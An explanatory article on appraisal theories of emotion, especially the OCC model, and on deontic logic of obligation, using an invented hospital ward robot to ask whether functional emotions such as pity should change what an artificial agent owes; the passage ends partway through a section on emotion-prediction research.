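# Appraisal Models of Emotion and Their Use in Machine Reasoning about Obligations

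## What are appraisal and deontic reasoning?

Appraisal theory is a family of psychological theories which hold that a person's emotions depend on how they evaluate what happens, so the same event can delight one person and frighten another. Deontic logic, which comes from philosophy, is the branch of logic concerned with obligation, permission and prohibition. Neither was originally developed for machines, but both are now used in work on artificial agents. Programmers who want a machine to follow rules around people have used deontic logic to state the rules. Those who want it to respond to people's feelings, or to have states that work somewhat like feelings, have mostly used appraisal theory. A machine built on both raises the question of whether its emotions, if that is the right word for them, should affect what it ought to do.

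### Appraisal

Two ten-year-olds play on opposite sides in a soccer match. At the final whistle, the winner is elated and the loser is miserable. They react differently to the same result because of what it meant for something each child wanted. *Young soccer players' reports of a tournament win or loss* describes a real case, in which forty-eight ten-year-olds gave accounts of their last match in a tournament, shortly after the game and again five weeks later. Winners and losers had very different emotional experiences of the same event. The winners' accounts were also more cohesive and focused more on what was central in the match.

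An appraisal is an agent's evaluation of a situation against its goals, standards or tastes. The children's case so far involves only a goal. But suppose the winning shot went in off a player's hand and the referee missed it. The losers might then be angry with the scorer as well as sad about the score. Their anger would require a standard, which is a norm they accept and use to judge what people do. In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, Ortony, Clore and Collins based their theory (OCC) on this sort of difference, with separate branches for reactions to events, actions and objects.

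The same person can also appraise the same thing differently from one moment to the next. *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion*, an article on programs that simulate emotion, describes a dove flying through an open window into a rehearsal. One actor looked surprised, backed away, and readied her umbrella as a weapon. When the bird got caught in a colleague's hair, the actor put up a hand to stop the others and moved in to help it. Her response went from flight to fight to rescue in about 2.6 seconds. Nobody controlled the event, but a plausible interpretation is that she first appraised the bird as a threat and then as a victim.

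Modern appraisal theory goes back to the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus. William James had proposed in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes, so that we are afraid because we tremble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes two problems with this view. Walter Cannon objected in 1929 that the visceral changes in fear and anger are indistinguishable, so they cannot be what makes the two emotions different. James also did not explain what causes the trembling in the first place. Arnold took up that second problem in 1960. She proposed that people evaluate their circumstances as good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. Fear comes from appraising something as bad, absent but possible, and hard to avoid, while joy comes from appraising something as good, present and easy to keep. By 1991, Lazarus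 was using six dimensions: whether the event matters to a goal, whether it helps or hinders that goal, what part of the person's sense of self is at stake, who deserves blame or credit, how well the person can cope, and what the person expects next. In his account, guilt arises when an event matters to a goal, hinders it, involves a moral transgression, and is the person's own fault, regardless of how well the person can cope or what they expect next.

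Psychologists still disagree about whether appraisals cause emotions or only distinguish one emotion from another. Most of the early evidence came from people's own reports. Critics have long argued that such reports show only what people think makes an emotion like guilt or fear appropriate, which is part of their concept of the emotion and may not be its cause. In *Psychological Construction in the OCC Model of Emotion*, Clore and Ortony (2013) take a position close to this for their own theory, treating appraisals as the aspects of a situation that distinguish one emotion from another, not as triggers. A programmer can write the same rule under either view, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to infer from the program how people work.

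Another old objection is that people react faster than they can reason. *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion* answers it by splitting the process in two. The agent builds a representation of its situation, sometimes slowly and by inference, and a separate step then appraises that representation quickly and automatically. This split is more a design assumption than a finding, but it does show that appraisal need not be slow.

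### Emotion, mood and display

Emotions usually have an object. A person is afraid of a dog, for instance, or angry that a train left early. People can also feel low or elated about nothing in particular, and many writers call such states moods. In the rehearsal, for example, the actors were still too keyed up to go on working after they had let the dove out of the window unharmed, even though the bird was gone. Other writers disagree that moods have no object. The philosopher Peter Goldie thought that a mood takes the whole world as its object. The distinction matters for obligations because pity for a particular person, unlike a gloomy mood, indicates whom to help.

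Having an emotion is also different from displaying one and from representing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emotion uses the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear to separate the parts of fear. She appraises the bear as dangerous, her heart speeds up, she feels something unpleasant, her eyelids rise and her jaw drops, she tends to flee, and her attention narrows. Theorists disagree about which of these parts are essential. A display is only the part that shows on the face or in the voice, and an animated character can produce it without any of the other parts. A representation is a piece of information about an emotion. A tutoring program that stores the entry "this student is frustrated" represents frustration but need not be frustrated itself, even if the entry is about its own state.

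Appraisal rules do not settle whether a machine could have an emotion in the full sense, which includes feeling it. The weaker notion of a functional emotion is often enough. A functional emotion is a pattern of behaviour that is caused by an internal state and resembles the effects of an emotion. It does not imply that the machine feels anything. If a stored value for fear makes a robot slow down, watch the doorway and drop its other tasks, the robot has functional fear, whatever its facial expression.

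### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

A program needs something to appraise events against. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its record of the current situation, its desires are the outcomes it is designed to bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. In each cycle, it updates its beliefs from what it senses, picks a desire it can now pursue, commits to a plan and takes the next step. Committing to a plan keeps the agent from reconsidering every decision in each cycle.

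According to Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, the predominant approach to specifying agents at the time was to treat them as systems one understands by attributing mental states to them. Their running example is a seller with 1,000 oranges. If stock allows, it accepts any offer of 2 euros or more, refuses any offer of 1 euro or less, and answers an offer in between with a counter-offer halfway between that price and 2 euros. One can describe this in BDI terms without assuming that the seller has a mind: the stock and the offer are beliefs, a good price is a desire, and an agreed shipment is an intention.

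Appraisal fits closely here because the question "is this good for my goals?" becomes a comparison between a belief and a desire. The psychologist Rainer Reisenzein has built a theory of emotion around that comparison. For example, a voter wants her candidate to win but expects the candidate to lose. When she learns that the candidate has won, the news conflicts with her earlier belief, which she experiences as surprise, and matches her desire, which she experiences as pleasure. The two feelings blend into happiness at the result. Both checks are easy to program, but they don't yet cover right and wrong, for which an agent also needs norms.

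### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic became a discipline with Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951. Logicians write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p" and usually define permission and prohibition in terms of obligation. Something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory, so P(p) means ¬O(¬p), where ¬ stands for "not". Something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory, so F(p) means O(¬p). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains that obligation behaves in this respect like necessity, and permission like possibility. But unlike something necessary, something obligatory may not be true, since people often fail to do what they are obliged to do.

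Logicians usually interpret these formulas by imagining all the ways the world could go and marking as acceptable those where everyone does what they ought. O(p) is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and P(p) is true if p holds in at least one. The standard system adds the principle ¬(O(p) ∧ O(¬p)), which means that nobody has a duty both to do and not to do the same thing. This follows from the assumption that at least one acceptable world exists. If O(p) and O(¬p) were both true, p would have to be both true and false in that world. The principle is equivalent to saying that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, which is how Furbach and Schon (2014) state it in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*.

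The principle that duties never conflict is a strong one, because people do make incompatible promises. Deleting it does not help much. In any system that keeps the other standard rules, one pair of contradictory duties makes everything obligatory, so the system cannot guide a robot's choices. Logicians who want to allow conflicts must also weaken another rule.

Many norms apply only under a condition, and writing these down turned out to be surprisingly hard. Roderick Chisholm showed why in 1963 with four sentences. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. Nothing is odd about this story, and no sentence in it follows from the others. Write g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", and the natural translation is:

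- O(g)
- O(g → t)
- ¬g → O(¬t)
- ¬g

The first two lines imply O(t), and the last two imply O(¬t). Under the no-conflict principle this is a contradiction, even though the story is ordinary and possible. Rewriting the conditionals in the same form does not solve the problem, because it makes one of them redundant. If the third line becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first. If the second becomes g → O(t), it follows from the last, because Jones does not go.

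Problems also arise when nobody has broken a duty. Furbach and Schon studied a well-known reasoning puzzle whose rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They wrote the rule as a norm of the form "if vowel, then it ought to be even". For a card showing an A, the logic correctly yields that the hidden number ought to be even. For a card showing a 7, it yields nothing about what the hidden letter ought to be, even though a vowel would break the rule, so they had to add a second norm by hand.

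The common remedy is a two-place operator. O(t | g) reads "t is obligatory given g", and on one early account it is true when t holds in all the best of the worlds where g holds. An unconditional duty, such as O(g), is then a duty under a condition that always holds. Chisholm's sentences become O(g), O(t | g) and O(¬t | ¬g), together with the fact ¬g. They no longer clash, because the best worlds overall are different from the best worlds where Jones stays at home.

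Researchers still disagree about when an agent may drop the condition and act on the plain duty. If Jones's staying at home were enough, then a man who is going to commit a murder would acquire a duty to commit it gently, as in James Forrester's example. A common compromise allows the agent to drop the condition only once it is settled and the agent can no longer change it. A machine that reasons about its own future failures needs some restriction like this, or it could excuse itself from a duty by predicting that it will not perform it.

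### The ward robot

In an invented case, a robot on a hospital ward has promised a patient, Ana, to bring her medicine by noon. On the way it finds that Ben, a porter, has blocked the corridor, which the ward's rules forbid. Then a visitor collapses on the route. If the robot stays with the visitor, it will not reach Ana in time. The case does not specify how badly Ana needs the medicine or whether a nurse is close enough to call.

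The three norms are O(deliver by noon | promise), F(block the corridor) and O(help | collapse). The promise and the collapse have both happened, so the robot seems to have two duties, to deliver and to help. These duties are logically consistent, unlike "deliver" and "do not deliver", but the robot cannot fulfil both this morning. Standard deontic logic still cannot accept both, because it combines them into a single duty to do both, and the usual assumption that "ought" implies "can" rules out such a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontic logic discusses a similar case, in which a parent has promised to meet someone for lunch but must rush a choking child to hospital. A common response is to treat the promise as a real but provisional duty, which gives way to the weightier one.

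Emotions could enter this case in two ways. In the first, an emotion follows from an obligation, such as reproach toward Ben. The robot has a goal and cannot get through, but that would be equally true if a burst pipe had closed the corridor. To reproach Ben, the robot must also accept the rule as a standard, believe that an action violated it, and believe that the action was Ben's. Without the rule, the robot would still be hindered but would have no ground for reproach. Lazarus's account of guilt has the same structure, except that the person who broke the rule is oneself. Klaus Scherer, another appraisal theorist, treated normative significance as a separate class among the things people check when they appraise a situation.

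With the visitor, the influence might run the other way, from emotion to obligation. Suppose the robot appraises the collapse as very bad for the visitor and so comes to pity her (functionally, at least). Does the pity change what it owes Ana? Perhaps only the collapse matters, since in the parent's case we can explain why the child's need outweighs the lunch without mentioning what the parent feels. We can test this by comparing two robots with the same beliefs and norms, only one of which has pity. If both ought to stay with the visitor, the pity altered no obligation. If only the pitying robot ought to stay, then pity has either become a condition of the duty, O(help | pity), or tipped the balance between two duties. The robot without pity would then be permitted to leave the visitor, a result few people would accept without further argument.

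Emotion might also change what the robot does without changing its obligations. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggested that emotions interrupt what an agent is doing and turn it towards something more urgent. Pity, for example, might make the robot notice the visitor in time to perform a duty it already had.

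## What does the Ortony-Clore-Collins theory claim?

The ward robot's reproach depended on a rule about corridors, and its pity depended on how bad the collapse was for the visitor. Ortony and colleagues built a classification of emotions from observations like these. In OCC theory, every emotion type is a positive or negative reaction to the consequences of an event, an agent's action, an object, or an event and an action together. Each type corresponds to a different kind of situation, as the person having the emotion understands it.

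### Goals, standards and tastes

People judge an event by its desirability, which is how much its consequences help or harm their goals. Goals are representations of how they want the world to be. They judge an action by how praiseworthy or blameworthy it is according to their standards. Standards are often moral but need not be. For example, a pianist who plays a wrong note falls short of a standard without wronging anyone. People judge an object by how much it appeals to their tastes, which are their lasting likes and dislikes. The theory uses "object" broadly to include things like a song, a smell or a person.

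One occurrence can fall under all three headings. Suppose someone practises the trumpet next door at midnight. The noise keeps the listener awake before an early shift, which makes it an undesirable event. Playing at that hour is inconsiderate, which makes it a blameworthy action. The tune may be lovely, which would make it an appealing object. The listener's emotion depends on which of these she is attending to, and it can change within a few seconds.

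Ortony and colleagues sorted emotions by situation rather than by bodily signs because a sign such as a racing heart or a telling facial expression appears mostly when an emotion is intense, and the same sign can accompany several emotions. An uncomfortable feeling of warmth might separate strong anger from strong fear, but it can also come with embarrassment, and a mildly irritated person probably won't have it, though she will still be blaming someone for something. On their account, whether the emotion is faint or strong, fear is a negative feeling focused on a bad event that might happen, sadness is focused on a certain kind of bad event that has happened, and shame is focused on one's own blameworthy action.

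Ortony, Clore and Collins define their emotion types without relying on emotion words. "Joy" is a label for a positive feeling about a desirable event, and "fear" is a label for a negative feeling about the prospect of an undesirable event. Ordinary emotion words carry more meaning than this. "Grief", for example, implies intense sadness and usually weeping. Ordinary vocabulary also matches the types poorly. English has many words for kinds of fear, such as worry, dread and terror, but no single word for the feeling of someone whose fears have just come true, so the theory calls this type "fears-confirmed".

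Each type also has a fixed valence, meaning it is always positive or always negative. This rules out surprise, which can be pleasant, unpleasant or neither. Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009) endorse the requirement in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, partly because it gives a clear test for telling emotions from neighbouring states. They note that other researchers, going back to Darwin, count surprise as an emotion. Reisenzein's voter was partly surprised by the result, but in OCC theory its unexpectedness affects only the strength of her emotion.

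### The twenty-two types

The table lists the emotion types from the 1988 edition. They are grouped as in *Variables Influencing the Intensity of Simulated Affective States* (Elliott and Siegle, 1993), a paper about an early program that simulated emotions in a small society of agents. The table uses "pity" for the type that Elliott and Siegle call "sorry-for".

| Group | Emotion type | Eliciting condition |
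|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Joy | One is pleased about a desirable event |
| | Distress | One is displeased about an undesirable event |
| Fortunes of others | Happy-for | One is pleased about an event presumed desirable for someone else |
| | Pity | One is displeased about an event presumed undesirable for someone else |
| | Resentment | One is displeased about an event presumed desirable for someone else |
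| | Gloating | One is pleased about an event presumed undesirable for someone else |
| Prospects | Hope | One is pleased about a desirable event that may happen |
| | Fear | One is displeased about an undesirable event that may happen |
| Confirmation | Satisfaction | A desirable event that one expected has happened |
| | Disappointment | A desirable event that one expected has not happened |
| | Relief | An undesirable event that one expected has not happened |
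| | Fears-confirmed | An undesirable event that one expected has happened |
| Attribution | Pride | One approves of one's own praiseworthy action |
| | Shame | One disapproves of one's own blameworthy action |
| | Admiration | One approves of someone else's praiseworthy action |
| | Reproach | One disapproves of someone else's blameworthy action |
| Attraction | Liking | One finds an object appealing |
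| | Disliking | One finds an object unappealing |
| Compounds | Gratification | Pride joins joy about a related event |
| | Remorse | Shame joins distress about a related event |
| | Gratitude | Admiration joins joy about a related event |
| | Anger | Reproach joins distress about a related event |

Labels vary between authors. Adam and colleagues call the attraction emotions love and hate. Elliott had already used those names for two compounds he added, defining love as admiration combined with liking and hate as reproach combined with disliking, which brought his program to twenty-four types. The table has no emotion named guilt, but Lazarus's conditions for guilt are close to those for remorse.

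*Emotions as Heuristics for Rational Agents* (Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, 2007) arranges the theory's twenty-two emotion types as eleven pairs of opposites. Pity and gloating are one such pair, among the fortunes-of-others emotions. Both respond to something bad happening to another person, and they differ only in whether the agent is displeased or pleased about it. The theory describes which emotion goes with which appraisal, and nothing in the eliciting conditions makes gloating a mistake. A designer who wants a robot that pities and never gloats has to ensure this through the robot's goals and attitudes.

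The conditions also depend on what the agent believes, which may be false. Ortony and colleagues give the example of Othello, who wrongly takes Cassio's supposed actions as a threat to Desdemona's fidelity but whose anger and jealousy are still real. Likewise, if the visitor on the ward had only knelt to look for an earring, a robot that thought she had collapsed would still pity her. Classifying its emotion as pity would be correct even though its belief about her was false.

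### How the compounds work

Anger requires a link between the action one disapproves of and the event one is distressed about, so feeling reproach and distress at the same time is not enough. Suppose Ben has parked a bed across a corridor the robot was never going to use, and a burst pipe has closed the only other route to Ana. The robot disapproves of what Ben did and is distressed by the closed route, but it has no ground for anger at Ben because his action did not cause the delay. The definition of gratitude that Steunebrink and colleagues quote includes the same kind of link, since one approves of someone else's praiseworthy action and is pleased about "the related desirable event".

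A program checking for anger would therefore have to establish that an event is undesirable, that someone else's action is blameworthy, and that the two are connected. If the action is the agent's own, the emotion is remorse. If the event is desirable and the action praiseworthy, the emotion is gratitude when the action is someone else's and gratification when it is the agent's own. Anyone writing these conditions in formal logic has to settle details such as how close the connection must be and whether the agent must have foreseen the event.

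In the summary by Adam and colleagues, a person feels reproach when she attends only to whether an action conforms to standards, and anger when she also attends to its consequences. A ward manager who watches Ben on a camera might reproach him without being angry, because his action doesn't affect anything she wants. An agent built to enforce rules impartially would mostly be in her position, so it would reproach often but get angry only when a violation set back its own goals.

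### Intensity

The theory also describes what determines an emotion's strength. Desirability, praiseworthiness and appeal determine whether the emotion is positive or negative and have the most influence on its strength. Four other variables affect the strength of every type of emotion. Sense of reality is how real the situation seems to the person, proximity is how close it feels, for instance in time, and unexpectedness is how much it surprises her. Arousal is how activated her body already is, perhaps because of something unrelated.

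Other variables affect only one group of emotions. Hope and fear depend on likelihood. A robot with ten minutes left and a clear corridor has more reason for hope than one with two minutes left. Satisfaction and disappointment also depend on effort, so failing after an hour's work is worse than failing after a minute's. Emotions in the fortunes-of-others group depend on how much one likes the other person and whether one thinks she deserves what happened. Either variable can strengthen one emotion in the group and weaken another. Someone who thinks a colleague deserved her promotion will be happier for her, or resent her less.

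Attribution emotions depend on expectation deviation, which is how far an action departs from what one would expect of that person or of someone in that role. A doctor who revives someone is doing her job. If a passing teenager does the same thing, people will admire him more, even though the action is equally good.

Some of these variables make the strength of the robot's pity a poor measure of the strength of its duty. If two visitors collapse in exactly the same way, the robot will feel more pity for the one it likes. The difference will grow if it also thinks the other visitor fell because he ignored a warning sign. This is plausible as a description of people, but few would accept that the robot owes more help to the visitor it likes.

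Violating a standard can also matter more than upholding it. Elliott and Siegle point out that committing a crime is blameworthy, but refraining from one is not normally praiseworthy. Some goals are similar, since getting cancer is very distressing but people are not ordinarily happy about not getting it. They therefore let a standard's importance differ depending on whether someone violates or upholds it. Ben earns reproach when he blocks the corridor but no admiration when he leaves it clear. If an agent admired people every time they followed a rule, it would admire them constantly, and we would learn little about them from its admiration.

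The book's rule for joy shows how the variables combine. For a person p, an event e and a time t, it has two steps:

- If desirability(p, e, t) > 0, then potential(p, e, t) = f(desirability, global variables).
- If potential(p, e, t) > threshold(p, t), then intensity = potential − threshold. Otherwise, intensity = 0.

If getting the medicine to Ana on time gives the robot a joy potential of 6 and its threshold for joy is 4, the intensity of its joy is 2. If the threshold rises to 7, the intensity is 0 and the robot feels no joy, even though the delivery is just as desirable. Meeting the eliciting condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient for feeling an emotion.

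The book does not specify the function f. In *A Formal Model of Emotions*, Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer interpret the potential as a weighted sum of the variables, while Elliott and Siegle multiply the variables. Elliott and Siegle's main variables range from 0 to 10, weaker ones from about 0 to 3, and those that can only reduce an emotion's intensity from 0 to 1. They call these ranges arbitrary and do not claim that they match human psychology.

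A program could fairly be said to follow the theory whether it multiplies these variables or adds them, but the choice can decide whether there is an emotion at all. Suppose the visitor's collapse is part of a training drill. The robot rates a collapse at 8 for badness, its sense of reality is 0.25, and its threshold for pity is 3. Multiplying gives a potential of 2, which is below the threshold, so the robot has no pity during the drill. In a real emergency, with a sense of reality of 1, the potential would be 8 and the intensity 5. If the robot instead adds the variables, with a weight of 1 for badness and 2 for sense of reality, the drill gives a potential of 8 + 0.5, or 8.5. The robot then pities the actor at an intensity of 5.5, compared with 7 in a real emergency.

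According to Steunebrink and colleagues, the theory gives no values for the thresholds for feeling emotions but suggests that they depend on mood, so that a good mood raises the thresholds of all eleven negative types, including pity, reproach, shame and remorse. A robot in a good mood might correctly register that the visitor has collapsed, and that this is very bad for her, yet feel no pity. If its duty took the form O(help | pity), its good mood could cancel that duty. A designer can avoid this by making the duty conditional on the appraisal instead of the felt emotion.

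Mood can also change which emotion dominates. Elliott and Siegle describe a simulated agent who loses her job and feels both sadness about the comfort and companions she has lost and fear about money. Raising her prior anxiety makes fear the main emotion, while raising her prior depression weakens the fear and deepens the sadness. They also observe that two agents can be equally angry for different reasons, one because she already felt unwell and the other because she was already annoyed with the culprit. Their program passes those reasons, and not just a single number for anger, to the part that selects actions, because the two agents might sensibly do different things.

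The theory gives a starting value for an emotion's intensity but does not specify how the intensity fades. Anyone who wants the robot's anger at Ben to end by the afternoon must add a rule for that.

### The ward robot's emotions

At eleven o'clock the robot sets off with Ana's medicine. Delivering it on time is one of the robot's goals, and success looks likely, so the robot has hope. Then it finds that Ben has blocked the corridor. The delay is undesirable, which produces distress, and late delivery is now more likely, which produces fear. Ben's action also broke a rule that the robot accepts, which produces reproach. Because Ben's action caused the delay, the reproach and distress combine into anger.

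When the visitor collapses, the robot pities her, and its fear about the delivery grows. Both emotions come from the same event, which the robot appraises once for its effect on the visitor and once for its effect on the promise. Adam and colleagues give a similar case. You and a friend apply for the same job, you believe your CV is better, and then you learn that your friend got the job by exaggerating his publications. You might be disappointed about the outcome, happy for your friend and reproachful about the cheating, all at the same time. Under the theory, none of these emotions has to override the others, and how much each one matters depends on the intensity variables.

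Suppose the robot stays with the visitor and noon passes. Its hope turns into disappointment and its fear into fears-confirmed. It pities Ana, who is still waiting. If its help saves the visitor, it can have gratification, which combines pride in a praiseworthy action with joy in the result. It may also have remorse, because the same decision broke a promise and left Ana without her medicine. Gratification and remorse are opposites, but Steunebrink and colleagues allow an agent to have both about one event if they concern different parts of it. Here, the gratification is about the visitor and the remorse is about Ana.

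Whether remorse is appropriate depends on how the designer has written the robot's norms. If the promise still counts as a standard, the robot has violated it, and remorse is appropriate even though staying was the right choice. If the promise was a provisional duty that lapsed when the visitor fell, the robot has violated nothing. It can be distressed that Ana went without her medicine, but it has no grounds for shame and therefore none for remorse.

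In a happier version, a nurse takes over with the visitor and the robot reaches Ana at two minutes to twelve. Its emotions are relief that the delay it feared did not happen, satisfaction that the delivery it hoped for did, joy at the result, and a happy-for emotion on Ana's behalf. It admires the nurse for stepping in and is also grateful to her because her action made the delivery possible.

The four remaining types are resentment, gloating, liking and disliking. Resentment would require the robot to be displeased by someone's good luck, for example if another patient got her medicine first. Suppose the head nurse then reprimands Ben and the robot is pleased. The table classes this as gloating, because the robot is pleased about something undesirable for someone else. Most people would call it satisfaction at seeing justice done, at least if Ben deserved the reprimand. The type is therefore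 wider than the English word, and the decent cases differ from the nasty ones in whether the person deserved what happened. Liking and disliking require tastes, which a delivery robot may not have. A designer could give it a dislike of cluttered corridors, but that would be an attitude to corridors, not to Ben.

### What the authors wanted it for

In the preface to the first edition, Ortony and colleagues set a modest goal. Many theorists had argued that appraisal was central to emotion, but nobody had said much about how appraisals are made. The authors wanted to convince readers that a systematic account was possible, and cared less about whether their own version was correct. They called the point where they stopped dividing emotions into types somewhat arbitrary. Going further was possible, but finer types would tie the theory more closely to one culture's way of seeing the world. (Their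 working title was *Principia Pathematica*, until friends warned that it might end up on the medical shelves.)

Ortony, Clore and Collins also meant their 1988 book for programmers. In a passage quoted by Adam and colleagues, they wanted an account that an AI system could use to "be able to reason about emotion". Reasoning about emotions is a different task from having them. To work out that Ana will be angry if her medicine is late, a program needs beliefs about Ana's goals and standards, but no goals or standards of its own. It could also use the theory in reverse. If Ana sounds angry, it could look for an undesirable event and for someone she might blame. Elliott and Siegle's agents have simulated emotions that come from their own appraisals, and they also reason about which emotions other agents are probably having.

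Ortony and colleagues were optimistic partly because of how people read fiction. A novelist can describe a situation and leave readers to infer what the character feels, and readers across many decades make much the same inference. They cite the linguist Anna Wierzbicka on Tolstoy, who sometimes lacked a word for a character's feeling and wrote that he felt as one would feel in such a situation. If readers can do this reliably, they presumably share an implicit theory that links situations to emotions, and someone could try to write it down. The readers' agreement is decent evidence that people have such a theory, but weaker evidence that the theory is true of the emotions themselves.

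They also borrow an example from Herbert Simon. An ant crossing a beach takes a complicated path because of the pebbles and dunes, though the ant itself may be following simple rules. Emotions might be similar, with much of their variety coming from the situations people face and how they understand them. If so, a short list of conditions would explain much of that variety.

Ortony, Clore and Collins acknowledge that their list is only a partial account of emotion. They describe the goals, standards, tastes and situations that distinguish one emotion from another, but not the mental processes that produce the emotion. They also don't try to explain how someone comes to see a situation in a particular way, which they regard as a large part of how individuals and cultures differ. The theory therefore doesn't explain how the ward robot would tell a collapsed person from a kneeling one, or a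 careless porter from one who left the bed there to answer an emergency call. Steunebrink and colleagues report that the AI researcher Aaron Sloman's framework would class the model as broad but shallow, because it covers many emotions but explains little about the kind of mind that could have them. They accepted this because they wanted a usable program and weren't trying to reconstruct a human mind.

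### From eliciting conditions to emergence conditions

Ortony and colleagues published a second edition in August 2022. It has a fuller treatment of intensity, revised formal rules for several types, and a new chapter by Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella on the theory's influence in computing. It also increases the number of types from twenty-two to twenty-four, which Ortony and colleagues say shows that the theory is easy to modify. Elliott had already reached twenty-four in 1992 by adding his versions of love and hate, so a program with twenty-four types could be using either list.

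Ortony, Clore and Collins also replaced the term "eliciting conditions" with "emergence conditions". In the preface to the new edition, they explain that the old term suggested emotions are "things" waiting for the right conditions to set them off. They now think of emotions as more like thoughts, which people construct, often without realising it. This continues Clore and Ortony's 2013 position that appraisals distinguish emotions and do not trigger them. *Comment* (Brosch, 2013) discusses a way of dividing the field that merges "noncausal" appraisal models like theirs into constructivist theories, in which people assemble each emotion as it occurs from more general ingredients.

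Much of the computing literature had taken the earlier wording literally. *A formal model of emotion triggers* (Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, 2011) treats the theory's conditions as triggers of emotions. That is a reasonable way to build a program. If a programmer deletes the robot's belief that Ben blocked the corridor, the robot's anger disappears, because the rule for anger includes that belief. The corresponding claim about a person would have to be tested by experiment. Someone who learns that Ben was innocent might stay angry for a while and look for another person to blame. In its later form, the theory does not predict what will happen to her feelings. It does imply that if she no longer blames anyone for the delay, any negative feeling that remains is not anger.

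Ortony and colleagues also share some of the critics' worry about the evidence. They suspect that much of what psychologists seem to have learned about emotions may be about people's concepts of emotions instead. A good model of those concepts may be enough for a program that only has to predict what Ana will say she feels, but a program meant to work the way human emotions work needs evidence about the emotions themselves.

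## How well does the theory fit human emotions?

Several rival appraisal theories each describe something about emotions that OCC theory leaves out. Psychologists have tested the general idea of appraisal many times, but they have seldom tested OCC specifically, and their results often support less than they seem to.

### Four accounts of a late delivery

Suppose no visitor collapses, but Ben's bed delays the robot for so long that Ana's medicine hasn't arrived by ten past twelve. A nurse tells her that a porter blocked the corridor against the rules, and Ana gets angry. According to OCC theory, her anger combines distress about the delay with reproach toward Ben. Beyond that, the theory only lists what makes her anger stronger or weaker.

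Lazarus grouped his six dimensions into two parts. Primary appraisal covers what is at stake for Ana, and secondary appraisal covers blame, her options and her expectations. His theory also covers coping, which is what she does about the problem or about her own feelings. She might ring for the nurse or remind herself that ten minutes will do her no harm. The reminder makes the delay matter less to her, so her anger fades. OCC does not describe how people calm themselves down, so a program that used only its rules could not predict that the reminder would reduce her anger.

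According to *Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, a chapter of a university textbook, Scherer's model has four checks that happen in order: relevance, implications, coping potential and normative significance. Ana notices that it is past noon and that this concerns her. She works out what the delay will mean for her, judges how well she can deal with it, and only then compares Ben's action with her standards. If Scherer's order is right, her first feeling cannot be reproach, because she has not yet considered whether Ben did anything wrong. The early checks are more primitive and universal, and the later ones are more cultural. Novelty is part of the relevance check, so the model has a place for surprise, which OCC excludes. Scherer also expected the checks to change a person's heart rate, facial expression and voice as they proceed, whereas OCC makes no predictions about the body.

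The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda concentrated on action tendencies, which are states of readiness to act in a certain way. If Ana is angry, she is ready to confront Ben or demand that someone move the bed. If she is sad, she may turn to the wall and stop asking. She can have the tendency without acting on it. OCC distinguishes her anger from her sadness by what each is about, but it does not cover what either would lead her to do. Anyone who wants a robot's anger to affect its behaviour therefore has to add the link between emotion and action.

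Much of this adds to OCC without contradicting it, but the two theories conflict over coping potential. Scherer would expect a patient who feels able to do something about the porter to get angry, and one who feels powerless to be sad or afraid. OCC's rule for anger does not include power, so it assigns both patients the same emotion. Researchers can test such rival predictions. In *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events*, Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990) compared Roseman's hypotheses about sixteen emotions with hypotheses they derived from Arnold and Scherer, and found support for many links between appraisals and emotions.

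### How people explain emotions

A link between blame and anger could support three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that people use appraisals to explain and predict emotions, rightly or wrongly, and researchers can test this by asking onlookers. The second is that appraisals accompany emotions, so that angry people do usually blame someone. Testing this requires data from people who are feeling the emotions. The third and strongest claim is that appraisals cause emotions, so that Ana would not have become angry if she had not blamed Ben. To show this, researchers have to change an appraisal and see what happens to the emotion.

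Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, asked 554 onlookers to predict the emotions of players in a British television game. In the game, two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The onlookers saw a player's photo, the size of the pot (from $2 to $207,365) and both choices, then rated how strongly the player would feel each of twenty emotions.

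The onlookers' predictions depended on more than how much money the player won. When the opponent stole and the player got nothing, they predicted more envy and contempt if the player had split, and more guilt if the player had also stolen. For a given pot, they predicted about as much joy for a player who split and took half as for one who stole and took all of it.

Houlihan and colleagues then wrote a program to reproduce these predictions. It infers what a player probably wanted and expected from the player's choice, assuming that people tend to choose what has the highest expected value for them. This value includes money, a dislike of ending up ahead of the other player, a dislike of ending up behind, and how the choice will look to the audience. The program then compares the result with what the player wanted and expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen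 differently. Finally, it converts these comparisons into strengths for the twenty emotions, using weights learned from the onlookers' answers.

For example, suppose Arthur splits a pot of $100,000, thinking it 80% likely that Bella will split too, and she steals. In plain dollars, he expected $40,000 (0.8 × $50,000) and got nothing, so his prediction error is −$40,000. If Bella had split, he would have had $50,000. The program weights that difference by his 80% belief, which gives $40,000 again. If he had stolen, he would still have nothing, so he has no financial reason for regret. But Bella would also have nothing, so a player who hates coming off worse might still wish he had stolen. (The real program uses a logarithmic scale for money and also weights each amount by how much the player seems to care about it.)

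The researchers tested the program on the predictions of another 1,512 people about twenty players, each with a photo and a short description, such as a software engineer or a city councillor. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| Version of the program | Agreement on emotions | Agreement on how players differ |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inferring wants and expectations from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
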